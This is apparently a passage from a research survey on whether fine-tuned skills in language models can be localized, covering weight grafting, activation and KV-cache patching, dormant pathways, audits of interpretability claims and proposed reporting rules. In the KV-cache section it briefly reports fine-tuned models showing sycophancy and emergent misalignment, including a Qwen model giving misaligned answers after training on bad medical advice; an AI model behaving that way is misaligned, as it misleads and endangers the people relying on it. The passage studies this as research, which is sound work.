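To find out how Llama does the task, Prakash and colleagues looked for attention heads that affected the answer, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. After pruning, they had a circuit of 72 heads in four groups:

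- *Structure readers* collect information from the part of the text around them.
- *Position detectors* work out where in the list the right object is.
- *Position transmitters* carry that position to the last token.
- *Value fetchers* use it to look up the object and copy it to the output.

They tested the circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output, while keeping all the feed-forward networks. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

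| Model | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Share of score kept | Share of gain over Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 66% | 100% | – |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% | – |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% | 44% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% | 38% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0% to 1%, so the fine-tuned models still use Llama's circuit. But the 88% and 89% include what Llama could already do. Llama's circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the 72 in Llama's circuit. The added heads performed the same functions as the original ones.

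They then used cross-model patching to find which step had improved. They ran Goat and Llama on the same prompt, copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat into Llama, and repeated this with FLoat in place of Goat. Copying the value fetchers' outputs brought Llama up to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. The two effects add up to more than the whole gain because better position information makes the value fetchers work better, so part of the gain is counted twice.

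Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism Llama already had, and the circuit results support this well. Llama could even use another model's activations, which is striking because fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode information.

The patching result shows that the improvement passes through the value fetcher heads, but the weights responsible could be theirs or those of any layer below them. These heads act directly on the output, so almost any improvement earlier in the network would show up in what they write. Patching them is therefore close to the trivial case of patching at the top of the network.

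### What "located" means when the mechanism was already there

In a toy model, an early weight *a* sets the strength of a signal, and a later head with weight *b* reads it. The model answers correctly when *a* × *b* exceeds 0.8. The base model has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 1, so it fails. Fine-tuning raises *a* to 1 and leaves *b* unchanged.

| Test | On *a* | On *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Graft the fine-tuned value | skill appears | no change |
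| Revert to the base value | skill disappears | no change |
| Set to zero | skill disappears | skill disappears |
| Copy the output into the base model | skill appears | skill appears |

The skill gain is located in *a*, because that is where fine-tuning made the difference. It is still fair to say that the *mechanism* includes both *a* and *b*, and that the gain reaches the output through *b*. Zeroing and activation patching can't distinguish the part where the gain is located from the part it passes through.

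When fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism, a localization claim should specify three things: the weights that changed, the mechanism they improved, and the activations that carry the improvement. "Arithmetic training improved entity tracking through the value fetchers" covers only the last two. To localize the improvement to particular weights as well, we would graft a proposed region into Llama and check whether accuracy still rises when we hold the value fetchers' outputs at their base-model values.

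This also limits what removal can achieve. Reverting *a* restores the base model, which already has most of the machinery for the skill, so a slight improvement anywhere in that machinery could bring the skill back.

### Weights in one place, activations in another

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two kinds of location directly. They studied instruction following in pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For each attention head and each unit of the feed-forward networks, they measured how far the base model moved toward the tuned one when they:

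- replaced that component's weights with the tuned ones, or
- replaced its activation with the tuned model's activation on the same prompt.

Replacing weights is a graft of a single component. The score was how closely an activation in a middle-to-late layer pointed in a direction associated with following the instruction. (Judging whole written answers would have been too unstable for such small changes.)

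On a task that requires answers in capital letters, replacing activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while replacing weights pointed mostly to feed-forward units in early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Disabling a few of the top heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Disabling the early units did more damage, and restoring them alone recovered more.

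Sun and colleagues infer that the early units produce a signal that the middle heads gather and pass on. As evidence, they traced backward from the top 20 heads to find the units that supplied them. On average across six tasks in the 3-billion-parameter model, about 35% of those units were also on the list from replacing weights. However, some overlap would be likely anyway, because both the tracing and the estimated effects of replacing weights multiply each weight's change by a gradient. A stronger test would graft the early units, hold the middle heads at their base activations, and check whether the effect disappears.

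Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar separation. The models judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The correct answer could be recovered from their activations with simple classifiers, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. For two models with publicly released intermediate checkpoints, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, which traced the change to weights in the early layers. Laubrock then swapped activations between checkpoints at chosen tokens. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change, while swapping those at the text itself did not.

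The weights that changed are thus in different layers from the activations that carry the change. In the layers where those activations are found, they are at the question rather than at the text it asks about. This fits Laubrock's conclusion that post-training mostly changed how the models use information about a text, not whether they have it. In one of the two models, though, activations at the text also contributed in the lower layers.

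In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ran the test in both directions on a wider range of behaviors. When a language model generates an answer, its attention heads read stored vectors, called keys and values, from every earlier token. They fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks each, then had the base model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, and vice versa. In the notation above, the stored vectors are M and the weights that generate the answer are *w*.

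| | Fine-tuned model needs its own stored vectors | Fine-tuned model can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| **They are enough for the base model** | Answering in German, refusing, writing in lowercase, sycophancy, most emergent misalignment | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **They are not enough** | Misalignment in Qwen, if the last token of the prompt is left out | Extracting data as JSON, parsing sentences, transcribing pronunciation |

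For example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, including those for the answer so far, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, about two thirds of the effect.

Fine-tuning seems to store habits, such as answering in German, in the vectors for a few prompt tokens that were the same in every training example. In Qwen2.5, giving the base model the fine-tuned model's stored vectors for the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) moved its output toward the fine-tuned model's. Adding the vectors for the fixed tokens between the user's text and the answer moved it moderately further. Capabilities, which are closer to what people usually mean by a skill, mostly depended on using the fine-tuned weights while the model was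 writing. But these results come from LoRA with a low learning rate. With a higher rate, or with ordinary fine-tuning, the models relied less on the stored vectors.

### Patching overwrites what came before

Nief and colleagues grafted weights in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* because patching an activation overwrites what the model computed earlier. If we copy the residual stream at layer 15, we also copy what layers 1 to 14 computed, so we can't tell whether layer 15 retrieved the information or just passed it along.

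This is a good objection to using patching to find the component that produces an effect, and grafting is the better tool for that. It doesn't apply to measuring mediation, where we only test whether the effect passes through the site, and patching is better than grafting for tracing that route. We can also reduce the problem by patching what a component adds to the residual stream instead of the stream itself, although a head's output still depends on what it reads, as the value fetchers show.

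### Dormant pathways

Researchers often suspect that a single direction in a layer's activations carries a piece of information, and they search for the direction that has the largest effect when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction found this way can act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number *x* it receives. It has three hidden activations, (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so *x* reaches the output only through *h*₃. *h*₁ is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. *h*₂ is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0.

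We now run the network on 2, which gives (2, 0, 2), and patch in the values from a run on 6 along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The two runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and are equal in *h*₂. The patch splits the difference in the disconnected *h*₁ equally between the two, which activates the dormant *h*₂ and gives (4, 2, 2). The output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, the same as if we had patched *h*₃.

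Patching *h*₁ and *h*₂ in full exposes the problem, because it changes nothing. Patching in both directions doesn't expose it. If we patch from the run on 2 into the run on 6, we get (4, −2, 6), and the output is 2.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of picking the right name in a sentence about two people. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference was gone.

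| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All of the feed-forward activations in layer 8 | −8% |
| One learned direction in them | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The feed-forward direction appears important, but most of its effect disappears when the part that can't influence the output is removed. The residual-stream direction passes the same check. Feed-forward networks have many directions that can't influence their output. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward network computes 3,072 activations and maps them to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect.

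It is disputable whether such a direction is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates of their toy network swaps the misleading direction and the real one, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which is genuine. But they argue that in a real model, this rotation would have to mix a feed-forward network's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

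Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general account that doesn't depend on settling this. Let δ be the difference between the two runs' activations at a site, and *g* the gradient of the output with respect to those activations. For small changes, patching the whole site has an effect of *g*·δ, and patching one direction *d* has an effect of (*g*·*d*)(*d*·δ). The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole site. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole site only if the combined effect of the other directions is in the opposite direction.

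For example, if δ = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between δ and *g* has an effect of 1.207, and patching only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. A method that rewards larger effects will choose the halfway direction, even though the entire change lies along δ.

In a small Qwen model, a standard search method found a direction just before the output that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect of replacing the whole input. Anyone who claims that a fine-tuned skill runs through one direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole site.

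### The choice of prompts and metric

Patching between prompts requires a second, altered prompt, and the choice of that prompt can determine which components look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. One attention head ranked second of 144 when the altered prompt used three different names, but fell outside the top 26 when the prompt only swapped the two names.

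A head's measured effect also depends on the direction of patching. Inserting one head's normal output into a run on the altered prompt raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.6, the largest effect of any head. Removing that output from a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.3, the twelfth-largest effect. Across all heads, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed in a single word, but as low as 0.10 on another task in a larger model.

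Cross-model patching doesn't require choosing an altered prompt, because both models read the same text, but a gap remains between the effects of inserting and removing activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this gap depends on how much the site changes, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how far the later layers depart from simply adding the effects of those two changes. We therefore expect the gap to be small after light fine-tuning and larger after heavy fine-tuning, which is a reason to run and report both directions.

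The conclusion can still depend on the metric. Patching Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name but changed its answer only 4.2% of the time, which is another reason to report a continuous score as well as accuracy. Joshi and colleagues point out that a patching result supports a claim about the tested prompts and the chosen metric, but doesn't show that the site is the only one with that effect.

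### Tracing a fact and editing it

If activation patching shows where a fact passes through a model, we might expect it to show where to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned in pretraining. It used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and store its activations.
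2. Add random noise to the tokens for "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
3. Restore the stored activations at one token in a few neighboring layers, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes a feed-forward matrix in one layer, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated the edit at different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where restoring the activations helped most.

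The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which is close to what tracing measures.

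They suggest that a fact that could be stored in many layers happens to be stored in some of them, so an edit to a different layer can override it. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They show that patching one direction in a feed-forward network is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of its output matrix. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This is consistent with Wang and Veitch's result with random attention heads, that a strong enough edit works in many places.

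Later results suggest that knowing the right weights can help where knowing the right activations did not. Boglioni and colleagues, for example, removed facts from weights known to hold them, and the removal lasted. Sun and colleagues used their weight-based scores to decide how much of each fine-tuned model to keep when merging several, and got the best average performance of the methods they compared.

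We would expect this if tracing finds mediators. In the example with *a* and *b*, tracing would highlight *b*'s output, and editing *b* could change the answer, but only reverting *a* would undo what fine-tuning did.

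## How published claims fare against the standards

Two audits have examined how well interpretability papers support their claims. Neither specifically samples claims about fine-tuned skills. However, the audits show two common ways that claims go beyond their evidence, and both apply to claims about fine-tuned skills.

### Wording that outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues judged their 186 claims by Pearl's ladder, a scheme named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder has three rungs, and each needs stronger evidence than the one below:

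1. *Association*: do A and B go together? For example, activations in layer 12 predict whether the model will add correctly.
2. *Intervention*: does changing A change B? For example, switching off a head lowers the average addition score.
3. *Counterfactual*: in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been? For example, the model answered 12 + 7 correctly, but would have got it wrong without that head.

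Each claim has two ratings, the rung its method can support and the rung its wording asserts. A probe can support a rung-1 claim, and activation patching can support a rung-2 claim. "Predicts" is rung-1 wording, "mediates" is rung 2, and "encodes", "stores" and "*the* circuit" are rung 3. The gap is therefore one rung when a paper uses activation patching to claim "the circuit", and two rungs when it uses a probe to claim "encodes".

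Of the 185 scorable claims, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. So 53.5% had some gap (95% interval 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, picked out the claims and coded them under human oversight. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% of the claims needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims separately. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. The second figure is below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set.

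The headline figure depends considerably on the annotator. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for one model to 66% for another, and Opus 4.5 itself found only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. The figure also depends on reading claims literally. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can read something, and Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an association, although their coding rules put it on rung 3. Without the 12 claims whose gap came entirely from conventional wording, the rate falls to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the rate measures how a reader might interpret a claim and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

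On this ladder, S and N are rung-2 evidence because both are averages over many questions after an intervention. The claim that the model needed a region for one particular answer is on rung 3 and, according to Joshi and colleagues, requires a model of what stays fixed. This requirement seems easier to meet for a region of parameters than for a concept such as honesty. A network that always picks its most likely next token is deterministic, so we can revert the region, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes.

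### Assumptions that go unstated

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for something else. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before a measured effect supports a causal claim. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the patch doesn't switch on a dormant pathway. They coded ten papers on four dimensions:

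| Question | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name the basis for it? | 0 do both; 2 make an explicit causal claim without a basis; 8 make an implicit one |
| Does the main text state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 in part; 4 not at all |
| Is there a test that could show an assumption to be false? | 0 yes; 3 in part; 7 no |
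| Does a performance measure stand in for the missing assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 in part; 2 no |

The two papers with a "no" in the last row are Makelov and colleagues' work on dormant pathways and a paper on the reliability of probing. Both were written to show how such measures can fail.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover four kinds of method, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate a rate. They then had two people code a list of 30 papers, which may overlap with the ten. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a performance measure in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

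The zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. They also agreed on only 57% of papers for this question, little better than chance.

A paper can also test an assumption without calling it one. For example, the film experiments in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* checked whether the last token mattered only because it was a preposition. For fine-tuned skills, the assumptions most worth stating are that the mask search didn't build the skill, which a high S relies on, and that mixing old and new values didn't break the model, which a high N relies on.

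Both audits cover how papers present their evidence, not whether that evidence meets the standards for a localized skill. A few recent claims about reasoning and medical skills are good test cases for the latter.

### The output projection and reasoning

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, hypothesize that reasoning depends mainly on the attention heads' output projection. They compared Qwen models before and after training on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projection changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix.

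How far weights move during fine-tuning is, on its own, poor evidence of where a skill is located. Panigrahi and colleagues found that the weights that had moved most made poor grafts. Lee and colleagues looked for reasoning layers by comparing activations, and their measure had essentially no correlation with how far each layer's weights had moved. In all 18 comparisons, grafts at the layers they chose beat grafts at the layers that had moved most.

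Shao and Wu then made a proper graft. They copied one type of matrix at a time, in every layer, from the reasoning model into the 1.5-billion-parameter model it came from, and tested the result on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Copied from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.7% | 2 |
| Output projections | 20.0% | 6 |
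| Query, key and value matrices | 0% | 0 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0% | 0 |
| Everything (reasoning model) | 23.3% | 7 |

Grafting the output projections gives an S of 80%, but that means the graft gained four problems where fine-tuning gained five. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the same graft made answers longer and brought no notable improvement. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch in the normalization layers, but copying those layers as well didn't help.

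For larger models, Shao and Wu turned to retraining. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they trained only the output projections, the normalization layers and the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The model scored 36.7% on AIME, up from 16.7% and equal to full training. On a science exam it scored 52.0%, up from 48.5%, compared with 59.1% for full training. As with bias terms, this shows that the output projection *can* learn much of the skill. They didn't train another type of matrix of similar size by itself, so we don't know whether others can too.

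Their removal test measured the wrong ability for this claim. They zeroed or randomized one type of matrix at a time in about 26 of the 64 layers and checked whether the model could still hold a conversation. It could after they did this to the output projections, but not after they did it to the feed-forward networks. They conjecture from this that the output projection serves reasoning while the other parts serve conversation. They never checked whether the damaged model could still reason, and they didn't revert the output projections of a reasoning model.

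### Middle and late layers in visual reasoning

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* divides the layers of vision-language models into thirds. It concludes that RL's gains come from changes in the middle and late thirds, and that those changes are transferable and necessary.

For each of three published training recipes, the researchers built models from every combination of thirds from before and after RL. These include the four models needed to compute S and N, although the researchers don't use them this way. The scores below measure what they call vision-to-reasoning alignment, the share of problems a model solves both from an image and from a written description of it. The region is the middle and late thirds.

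| Training recipe | Before RL | Graft | Reversion | After RL | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 55 | 59 | 57 | 61 | 67% | 67% |
| MMR1 | 46 | 51 | 56 | 54 | 63% | −25% |
| Revisual | 56 | 59 | 56 | 59 | 100% | 100% |

The first and third recipes favor the claim. In the second, undoing the changes to the middle and late layers made the model slightly better. RL added only 3 to 8 points here, so a few more or fewer correct answers would change these percentages a lot. The middle and late layers are also two thirds of all the layers, so we would expect them to carry much of any gain.

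The pattern does not hold on text-only reasoning problems. For MMR1, grafting the middle and late thirds added 1 point, while grafting the early third alone added 19.

To show necessity, the researchers repeated RL with one third of the layers frozen. They conclude that freezing the late third eliminates the gains, but their figures don't support this. Text-only reasoning rose from 26 to 34 both in ordinary RL and with the late third frozen. Alignment rose from 21 to 27 with the late third frozen, compared with 29 in ordinary RL. Even a clear result would not have shown whether the skill learned in ordinary RL depends on the late layers, since a model with frozen layers can learn the skill in others.

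In two of the three recipes, the graft also lowered the visual perception score by 5 and 7 points, slightly more than it added to alignment.

### A region the fine-tuned model can do without

Lee and colleagues' medical experiment is the clearest published example of a redundant region. Grafting six layers of the medical model into its parent gave an S of about 66%. Putting the parent's weights for those layers into the medical model changed its exam score from 73.0% to 73.8%, so N is about −9%. The 95% interval for N runs from −30% to 14% if the gap between the two models is treated as exact.

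The interaction N − S is therefore about −0.74, almost the same as in the earlier invented example of redundancy. The six layers can supply most of the medical gain, and the rest of the update can supply all of it. Lee and colleagues also conclude that the medical model's own competence didn't rest on those layers alone. The graft result by itself could have led someone to conclude that the skill was in layers 13 to 18 and that reverting them would remove it.

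*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into many separate features, to identify a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Deleting the set substantially lowered accuracy on mathematics, which alone would have suggested that the features were the skill. But adding the set to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from RL.

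The same paper shows that a measured skill gain can depend on the scoring method. It examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterward, judged by its single most likely answer. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, so scoring the best of 64 attempts would leave no gain on these problems to locate.

### Reasoning layers that depend on the questions

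Lee and colleagues' reasoning grafts have a different weakness, because the layers they selected changed with the problems they used. They first chose each range of layers using 87 mathematics problems. When they repeated the search with problems from AIME 2024, the new range overlapped the old one in only two of the six models, and with AIME 2025 it overlapped in none. Two ranges placed at random, each covering a quarter of a 32-layer model, would overlap about half the time.

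The AIME runs also performed worse as grafts. On the problems used to choose them, they beat the average of three random grafts in three of six models for AIME 2024 and one of six for AIME 2025. The runs chosen on the original problems did so in five of six. Lee and colleagues suggest that useful changes are easier to detect on problems within a model's ability than on problems it mostly fails. That may be right, but it is hard to call a region the location of reasoning if it moves when the questions change.

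Their evidence on side effects is better than most. They tracked individual problems, and the grafted models still solved 91.9% of those they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for grafts of equal width elsewhere. Average scores can hide such losses. When they grafted eight reasoning layers into the medical model at one position, its medical score didn't change, because it gained 134 correct answers and lost 134 others.

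### Rules for the marks

The comparison below scores ten claims, including four from the cases just described, against six standards. A claim meets a standard only if it passes a direct test:

| Standard | What counts as meeting it |
|---|---|
| Grafting | The region alone gives the direct base model at least 80% of the skill gain. |
| Removal | Setting the region back to its base values removes at least 80% of the gain. |
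| Side effects | Among several other abilities, some of them close relatives, even the worst hit changes far less than the target skill. |
| Stability | Repeated training on the skill leads to the same region, and more reliably than training on a different skill does. |
| Transfer | The piece carries the skill to a new dataset, training run or differently fine-tuned model, and beats a control piece. |
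| Mediation | Most of the effect of the region's weights disappears when the named activations stay at their base values. |

"Partly" means the evidence favors the claim but is indirect, covers only some of the models or datasets, shows a smaller effect, or lacks the control. "Failed" means the result went against the claim because S or N was below 20%, the region moved about as much as chance would predict, or, in most of the models, another ability declined about as much as the target changed. A dash means "not tested", which here means that none of the published results considered bear on the standard.

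Retraining a region doesn't count toward grafting. Zeroing or disabling a region counts as at most "partly" for removal, and copying activations counts only toward mediation. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but using 70% or 85% instead wouldn't change any mark in the first two columns.

### The marks

| Source | Proposed location and skill | Grafting | Removal | Side effects | Stability | Transfer | Mediation |
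|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | 0.01% of parameters, classification (SGD) | met | – | partly | partly | partly | – |
| *Dynamic Weight Grafting* | First entity and last token, new facts | met | met | – | partly | partly | – |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Parameters that RL changes, reasoning | – | – | – | partly | – | – |
| *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* | 1% of channels, science in other languages | – | – | partly | partly | partly | – |
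| Prakash and colleagues | Existing attention heads, entity tracking | – | – | – | partly | – | partly |
| Sun and colleagues | Early feed-forward units, following instructions | partly | partly | – | – | – | partly |
| Shao and Wu | Output projections, reasoning | partly | – | – | partly | – | – |
| *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* | Middle and late layers, visual reasoning | partly | partly | failed | partly | – | – |
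| Lee and colleagues | A run of layers, mathematical reasoning | partly | – | partly | failed | partly | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Six layers, medical questions | partly | failed | – | – | – | – |

The totals for each standard are:

| Standard | Met | Partly met | Failed | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Removal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Side effects | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
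| Stability | 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Transfer | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Mediation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

These ten claims were hand-picked to cover different tests and recent work on reasoning, and the marks reflect one reading of the evidence. The totals don't estimate how often claims across the field meet the standards.

No claim meets more than two standards, and over half of the table's 60 cells are dashes. Only the film experiments meet both the grafting and removal standards. Their region is a pair of token positions with all the weights used there, so none of the ten claims involves a small set of weights that passes both tests.

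Some marks are debatable. Mukherjee and colleagues get dashes for grafting and removal because their mask covers essentially the whole update. Panigrahi and colleagues' mark for stability is generous because they don't quantify the overlap.

The stability mark for the 1% of channels is generous too. The researchers found similar channels when they compared a general-purpose Qwen model with its mathematics version and with its coding version. But the general-purpose model is in both comparisons, so anything unusual about it would show up in both lists. (Their second example, with two models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2, has the same feature.)

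### Why so many tests are missing

The extra work required explains some of the dashes, but not those for removal. Anyone who has made a graft already has both sets of weights and the test questions, so a reversion needs only one more round of scoring and no training. Lee and colleagues' medical reversion took a single extra evaluation and completely changed the interpretation of the graft. It is more likely that researchers skip removal because they want to move a skill into another model and have little use for a version of the first model without it.

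Seven claims have some evidence of stability, but none has enough, because a full test requires training again, both on the same skill and on a different one. Among the seven, only Mukherjee and colleagues' evidence comes from measuring the overlap between two seeds. Much of the work on reasoning uses models released by companies, which usually release only one training run, so outside researchers can't make this comparison without paying for more training themselves.

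The compute needed to repeat training with different seeds varies a lot. Shao and Wu cite limited computing resources for not matching the training setup they started from, but their runs on the largest models typically took about six hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, five seeds for reasoning and five for another skill would take about 60 hours. Many laboratories have enough compute to do this for short fine-tuning runs, but often not for long RL runs.

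Small test sets add to the uncertainty, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Repeated sampling reduces the noise from a model's random choices, but not the uncertainty from having few problems. A test of side effects requires even more scoring because it depends on the worst of many noisy results.

A dash is also not always a fault. Many claims about weights name no activations, so mediation has nothing to test, and a claim about one particular model doesn't have to transfer to another. Leaving out tests of removal, side effects or stability is harder to excuse, because these are part of what "located in" means.

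### Does a useful intervention need a localization claim?

Some researchers would say that much of this testing is unnecessary. If copying some layers improves a model, a developer can copy them without determining where the skill is. Joshi and colleagues discuss a general form of this view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and others. In this view, researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge a method by its results on them.

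When Nguyen and colleagues removed the heads their search had picked, accuracy on new questions rose by 1.3 to 13.1 points across all 12 combinations of model and task. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show what the removed heads compute, but a developer who only needs better arithmetic may not need to know.

But their own theory suggests a reason to test for side effects. They analyze a small attention model that learns two tasks with a shared input U, which is 1 or −1. The first task should ignore U, and the second should multiply it by *a*. Training equally on both gives U a weight of *a*/2, and under the conditions they study, this weight ends up in one head. Each task then has a squared error of *a*²/4 from U. Removing the head lowers the first task's error to zero but raises the second's to *a*². If something similar happens in real models, testing only the improved task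 will miss the damage to the other.

In reply to the pragmatic view, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a chosen task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail on the real goal. They point to edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of text.

How much this matters depends on the use. A developer who wants to improve the parent of Lee and colleagues' medical model can graft the six layers, check the exam score and a range of other abilities, and stop there. But the graft's success is no guide to removing medical skills from the medical model or monitoring for them, because the region is redundant. The pragmatic view is therefore sound when we can test the finished model on nearly everything we will use it for, but much weaker for removal and monitoring, where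 the worry is usually about behavior the tests didn't cover.

### Proposals for common rules

Lin and Liu propose a rule of disclosure borrowed from economics, where authors are expected to state what their causal claims assume. A paper should:

- state in its abstract whether its claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refuting result for each core assumption
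- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

Papers that make no causal claims would be exempt. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become a formality and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate.

Joshi and colleagues' checklist is mostly about matching a claim to its evidence. Authors write down what they measured, compare the rung of their method with the rung of their claim, list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, and state which models and tasks the claim covers. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they either run a stronger test or weaken the wording. The checklist is easy to adopt, though researchers would first need to agree on which rung of the ladder "encodes" belongs to.

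*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of a paper at any time. Guidelines would be based on what proved useful there, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

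They model their guidelines partly on the reporting standard for microarray experiments in biology and a system for grading evidence in medicine. They want the guidelines to set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision, because a paper that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is.

For fine-tuned skills, a tracking system would help most with stability. One group could publish a region and its mask, another could repeat the training with a new seed, and a third could do the run on a different skill, so no single group would have to run the whole test. Disclosure rules would help more with removal, where the missing experiment takes little compute. A requirement to report the region's size and all four scores (base model, graft, reversion and fine-tuned model) would have immediately exposed the redundancy in the medical model. Anyone reading the visual reasoning paper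 for evidence of necessity would also have seen the MMR1 result.
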